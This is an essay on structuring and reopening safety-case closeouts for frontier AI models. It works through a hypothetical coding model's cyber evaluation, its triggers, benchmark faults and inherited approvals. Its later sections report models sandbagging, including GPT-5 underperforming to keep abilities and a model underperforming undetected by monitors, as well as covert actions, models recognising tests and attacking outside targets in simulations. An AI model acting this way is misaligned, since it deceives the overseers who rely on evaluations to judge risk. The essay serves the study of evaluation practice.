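Anthropic checked its old test runs because OpenAI had disclosed an attack. Anthropic's own approval of the test environments had not required a check. A better closeout would list the events that require someone to review it, and would record enough about the decision for that person to know what to redo.

Researchers have already proposed parts of such a document. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case for an advanced model: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that a model cannot give hackers significant help, and includes plans for revising that argument. Neither paper draws on failures such as Oconee or Challenger, which suggest further fields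 for a closeout.

### A record for Heron 2

Suppose a company wants to release Heron 2, a small, cheap model for writing software. Larger models are well past the company's cyber threshold, but the company judges that Heron 2 is below it. Testers gave Heron 2 120 hacking exercises, each of which required breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. The model solved 30. The threshold was 48, the average number solved by cybersecurity apprentices who had internet search but no AI help.

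In the last column, "published" marks a field that researchers have proposed for AI safety cases, and "inferred" marks one drawn from the cases in other industries.

| Field | Entry for Heron 2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Heron 2 cannot raise a technical person without security training to an apprentice's level at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Published |
| Version, tools and settings | Version 2.0, 1 October 2026; command line and debugger, no web browser; ten attempts per exercise; safeguards off; refusals count as solved | Published |
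| Evidence | Heron 2 solved 30 of 120, apprentices 48; the same program marked both; the company keeps all transcripts | Published |
| Assumptions | The exercises resemble real attacks; the marking is sound; the testers got the best out of the model; the model did not hold back | Published |
| Earlier studies searched | Company archive, two outside laboratories, public leaderboards. In one study the previous model solved 9 more exercises with a browser. The company set this aside because Heron 2 has no browser | Inferred from Oconee |
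| Dissent | One tester wanted a run with a browser; the head of testing refused for the same reason | Inferred from the NRC's procedures |
| Signer | The head of safety, who does not report to the head of product | Inferred from Challenger |
| Expiry date | 1 January 2027 | Inferred from periodic safety reviews |
| Reopening triggers | Any set-up solves 40 exercises; someone finds more than five faulty exercises; the company changes the model or its tools; someone wants to reuse the approval; attackers use the model in a new way | Published in outline; the numbers are inferred |

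Small details in a test's settings can decide the result. On one test of laboratory knowledge in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scores 63 per cent if refusals count as failures and 90 per cent if they count as successes. The warning level is 80 per cent, so a reader who does not know how refusals were counted cannot tell whether the model is above or below it.

Goemans and colleagues make the claim about one of the least demanding kinds of attack because, they argue, a model that cannot help with that kind is unlikely to help with harder ones. They admit that nobody can test for attacks nobody has imagined, so they want the developer to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new appears, and be able to take the model offline quickly.

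### Three events

Each event below happens to the original record, not to one that an earlier event has already changed.

In November, a customer connects Heron 2 to a web browser and a planning program and publishes the method. The company's testers repeat all 120 exercises with these tools, and the model solves 43, which is still below the threshold. But the margin has shrunk from 18 exercises to 5, and the score has passed the trigger of 40. The testers now have to look for set-ups that score higher, and the head of safety has to sign again or refuse.

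Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards for such techniques. They expect this to miss some, because people who find an improvement may keep it secret, so they suggest setting cautious thresholds. Heron 2's gap between 40 and 48 allows for these missed techniques.

The company already had a study and an objection from its own tester that pointed to the browser, so the closure was partly wrong when it was made, even though the better score looks like new knowledge. The head of safety should check whether other approvals also left out tools that customers could easily add.

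The second event is a faulty benchmark. A researcher discovers that the marking program rejects every correct solution to 24 of the exercises. Heron 2 and the apprentices necessarily failed all 24, so their scores are really 30 and 48 out of 96. Suppose, pessimistically, that the model could have solved all 24, and that the apprentices would have solved half of them, as they did with the rest:

- Heron 2: 30 + 24 = 54
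- Apprentices: 48 + 12 = 60

The claim would still hold. But if experts had marked the apprentices' work by hand, the apprentices' 48 would already include any of the 24 they had solved. The model's possible 54 would then exceed the threshold, and the company could no longer rely on the claim. The evidence field therefore has to record who or what marked the answers.

After repairing the marking program, the company can re-mark the saved transcripts or run the exercises again. Anthropic did both for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better filter found that the model had reached some answers on a web research test in unintended ways. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong without a new run, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. For a team of agents, it blocked the leaks and repeated 11 problems, of which 8 remained correct. Readers can see in the correction log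 which method Anthropic used, and therefore which figure comes from new runs.

A benchmark fault can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller relative of Astra, scored 81.7 per cent on a test that uses older, publicly known software flaws. On OpenAI's version with recent flaws, it succeeded at most 5.5 per cent of the time. The scores are not directly comparable because the first test gives partial credit, but OpenAI suspects exposure to the old flaws inflated the higher score.

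The third event is a successor model. The company trains Heron further on code and calls the result Heron 2.1, and a release manager proposes to reuse Heron's approval. A new generation can be much better at hacking. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a success rate of 42.4 per cent for Astra and 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model for such work. The same gain, about 12 percentage points, would take Heron from 30 exercises to about 44, past the trigger.

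| Field | Better tools | Faulty benchmark | Successor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Keep | Keep | Rewrite for the new model |
| Version, tools and settings | Add the new tools | Correct the marking rule | Rewrite |
| Evidence | Run all 120 exercises again | Re-mark or rerun the 24, for model and apprentices | Run all 120; keep the apprentices' results |
| Assumptions | Testers did not get the best out of the model | Marking was not sound | Check all four again |
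| Earlier studies | Look for other new tools | Find other approvals that used the benchmark | Search again |
| Dissent | Reread; the tester was right | Reread for doubts about marking | Ask the new testers |
| Signer | Signs again | Signs again | Signs a new record |
| Expiry date | Bring forward | Keep | Set a new date only for new tests |
| Triggers | Reconsider the margin | Recalculate the numbers | Add any reopening of Heron 2's record |

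### Inherited approvals

Developers often reuse earlier approvals, which can be sensible because a weaker model with the same safeguards should not be more dangerous than one whose risk the company has already accepted. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that do not advance the frontier. It judged in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was such a model. OpenAI skipped its tests for the highest level of biological capability on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the next level down.

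Deciding which model is weaker is difficult. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol scored at most 22.1 per cent, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.3 per cent. But when both models wrote similar amounts of text, GPT-6 Sol did better. A company could call GPT-6 Sol weaker or stronger depending on how much text it allowed. Heron's testers should compare the two versions both with the same text limit and at their best.

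An approval can also pass to a new product that uses the same model. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. For biology and hacking, OpenAI referred readers to Astra's results, but it ran new tests of how the agents behave over a long series of jobs. The share of runs with moderate breaches of authority rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent when the number of jobs between the first and the last doubled from five to ten, which tests of single jobs would not have revealed.

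When a company bases a model's approval on an earlier model's approval that was itself inherited, it needs to keep track of the chain. Anthropic's overall assessment of misalignment risk for Claude Opus 4.8 was unchanged from its assessments of two earlier models, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card. For Opus 5, Anthropic referred to the "very low" risk it had found for another model, Claude Fable 5. In August, after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, it raised the rating to "low". Its Risk Reports cover all its models together, so one new report can update many inherited approvals. A company that keeps a separate record for each model needs to link the records, or it may correct the original approval without updating those based on it.

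### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a dam, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

By 2025 testers had good reason to worry that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in a test in up to a third of some runs. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 deliberately underperforming so that it would not lose abilities it needed for a long-term goal. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported jointly that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from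 the model recognising the tests.

The rates below are from 2026. The figures for the OpenAI models count signs of awareness in their written reasoning. The Claude figure comes from the model's internal activity, as summarised in *Evaluation Awareness*.

| Model | Setting | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
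| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated repeats of OpenAI staff's coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated repeats of OpenAI staff's coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Various OpenAI models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behaviour tests | About 29% |

Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. The simulated tasks were more convincing, but Astra still mentioned testing far more often in them than models had in the original work.

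Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' families of closed models. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted.

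Evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic again found only modest effects, but called the trend worth watching. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which awareness that models expressed in writing had limited effect on their behaviour. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI excluded every simulated task in which either model had mentioned testing. This is reassuring, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

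Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it thinks nothing it does is real. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack outside targets in simulated hacking tests, but could not tell how much the model's behavior was influenced by its suspicion that it was in a simulation.

The danger with Heron 2 is that it might deliberately fail a hacking exercise. Recognizing that it is an exercise is not alarming on its own, because any model can do that. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be capable of failing deliberately. Two years later, OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing. The assumption that a model did not hold back therefore needs a date and a fresh check for each new model.

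Goemans and colleagues propose training a copy of the model on correct solutions and looking for a sudden jump in its score. The training should make it harder for a model to keep hiding its ability, but poor examples might fail to bring the ability out. A cruder check, inferred from OpenAI's treatment of refusals, is to count a failed exercise as solved if the model wrote about the consequences of a high score. If there were 9 such exercises, Heron 2's score would be 39, still below the threshold.

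### Months instead of decades

Nuclear operators review a plant about every ten years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. At that pace, it would release 60 models in ten years. A three-month expiry date suits Heron 2 better, but the closeout still needs its triggers, because a new tool may appear the week after it is signed.

Feakins and colleagues note that older industries maintain a safety case until decommissioning. AI developers can do the same for a model they run themselves. But if they publish the model for anyone to download, they cannot take it back, so reopening the closeout may come too late to help. The closeout for such a model therefore needs a wider safety margin at the start.

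Fast releases also leave little time to test. thezvi judged that Anthropic had not allowed enough time to test Opus 4.6, and quoted Peter Wildeford's objection that Anthropic had used the model to debug its own evaluation software. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the related criticism that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

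AI developers also lack the long failure records that dam engineers have, but they can repeat a test thousands of times. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor never flagged Astra for behaviour at the most severe level, which means acting as part of a broader misaligned plan. When there are no cases in a large sample, a rough upper limit for the true rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is three divided by the sample size:

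3 ÷ 54,218 ≈ 1 in 18,000.

No dam owner could run such an experiment. But the limit holds only if the simulated tasks resemble real use and the monitor recognises such behaviour. It is also not very low for a popular product, since it would allow about 55 cases a day if people gave the model a million daily tasks.

### Ignored triggers, paperwork and false alarms

Lawrence Mulloy placed a constraint on every shuttle launch and then waived it six times, so we can reasonably doubt that AI companies will obey their own triggers. Goemans and colleagues list several ways their argument could fail, including the strong incentives against shutting down a model or withdrawing it from the market.

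Heron 2's approval should therefore lapse unless the head of safety signs again, so that nobody can extend it by doing nothing. The first response should also be mild enough for the company to accept. At 40 exercises, the company starts a two-week review while customers continue to use the model. At 48, or if the review isn't finished in time, it blocks requests for help with hacking but keeps the model available for other uses. These rules are inferred from the shuttle case and from the US Energy Department's practice of restricting first and arguing afterwards. They won't stop a company determined to rewrite its triggers, but if the triggers are public, outsiders can ask why they were changed.

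Another objection is that the record will become mere paperwork, as the Nimrod's safety case did. A hurried company could copy all nine fields from its last model's record, or choose tasks that its model is bad at, and the record would still look complete. Goemans and colleagues raise the second danger and suggest having outsiders validate the choice of tasks. Another inexpensive check, which is inferred rather than taken from a source, is to give the record and an invented event to someone who did not write it, and ask what the company would have to redo. If they cannot work it out, the record needs rewriting.

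The last objection is that constant reopening would stop useful work. Reviewers can limit this by reopening only the affected fields, as the NRC did when it left one part of the strainer issue open. The company also has to set its triggers far enough from the measured score. Suppose that Heron 2 has a 25 per cent chance of solving each exercise, independently of the others. Its score would then vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of

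√(120 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.7 exercises.

An unchanged model would reach the trigger of 40 in only 2 or 3 per cent of repeat runs. If the company had set the trigger at 33, the closure would be reopened by chance in about 30 per cent of repeat runs, and staff would soon learn to ignore the trigger.
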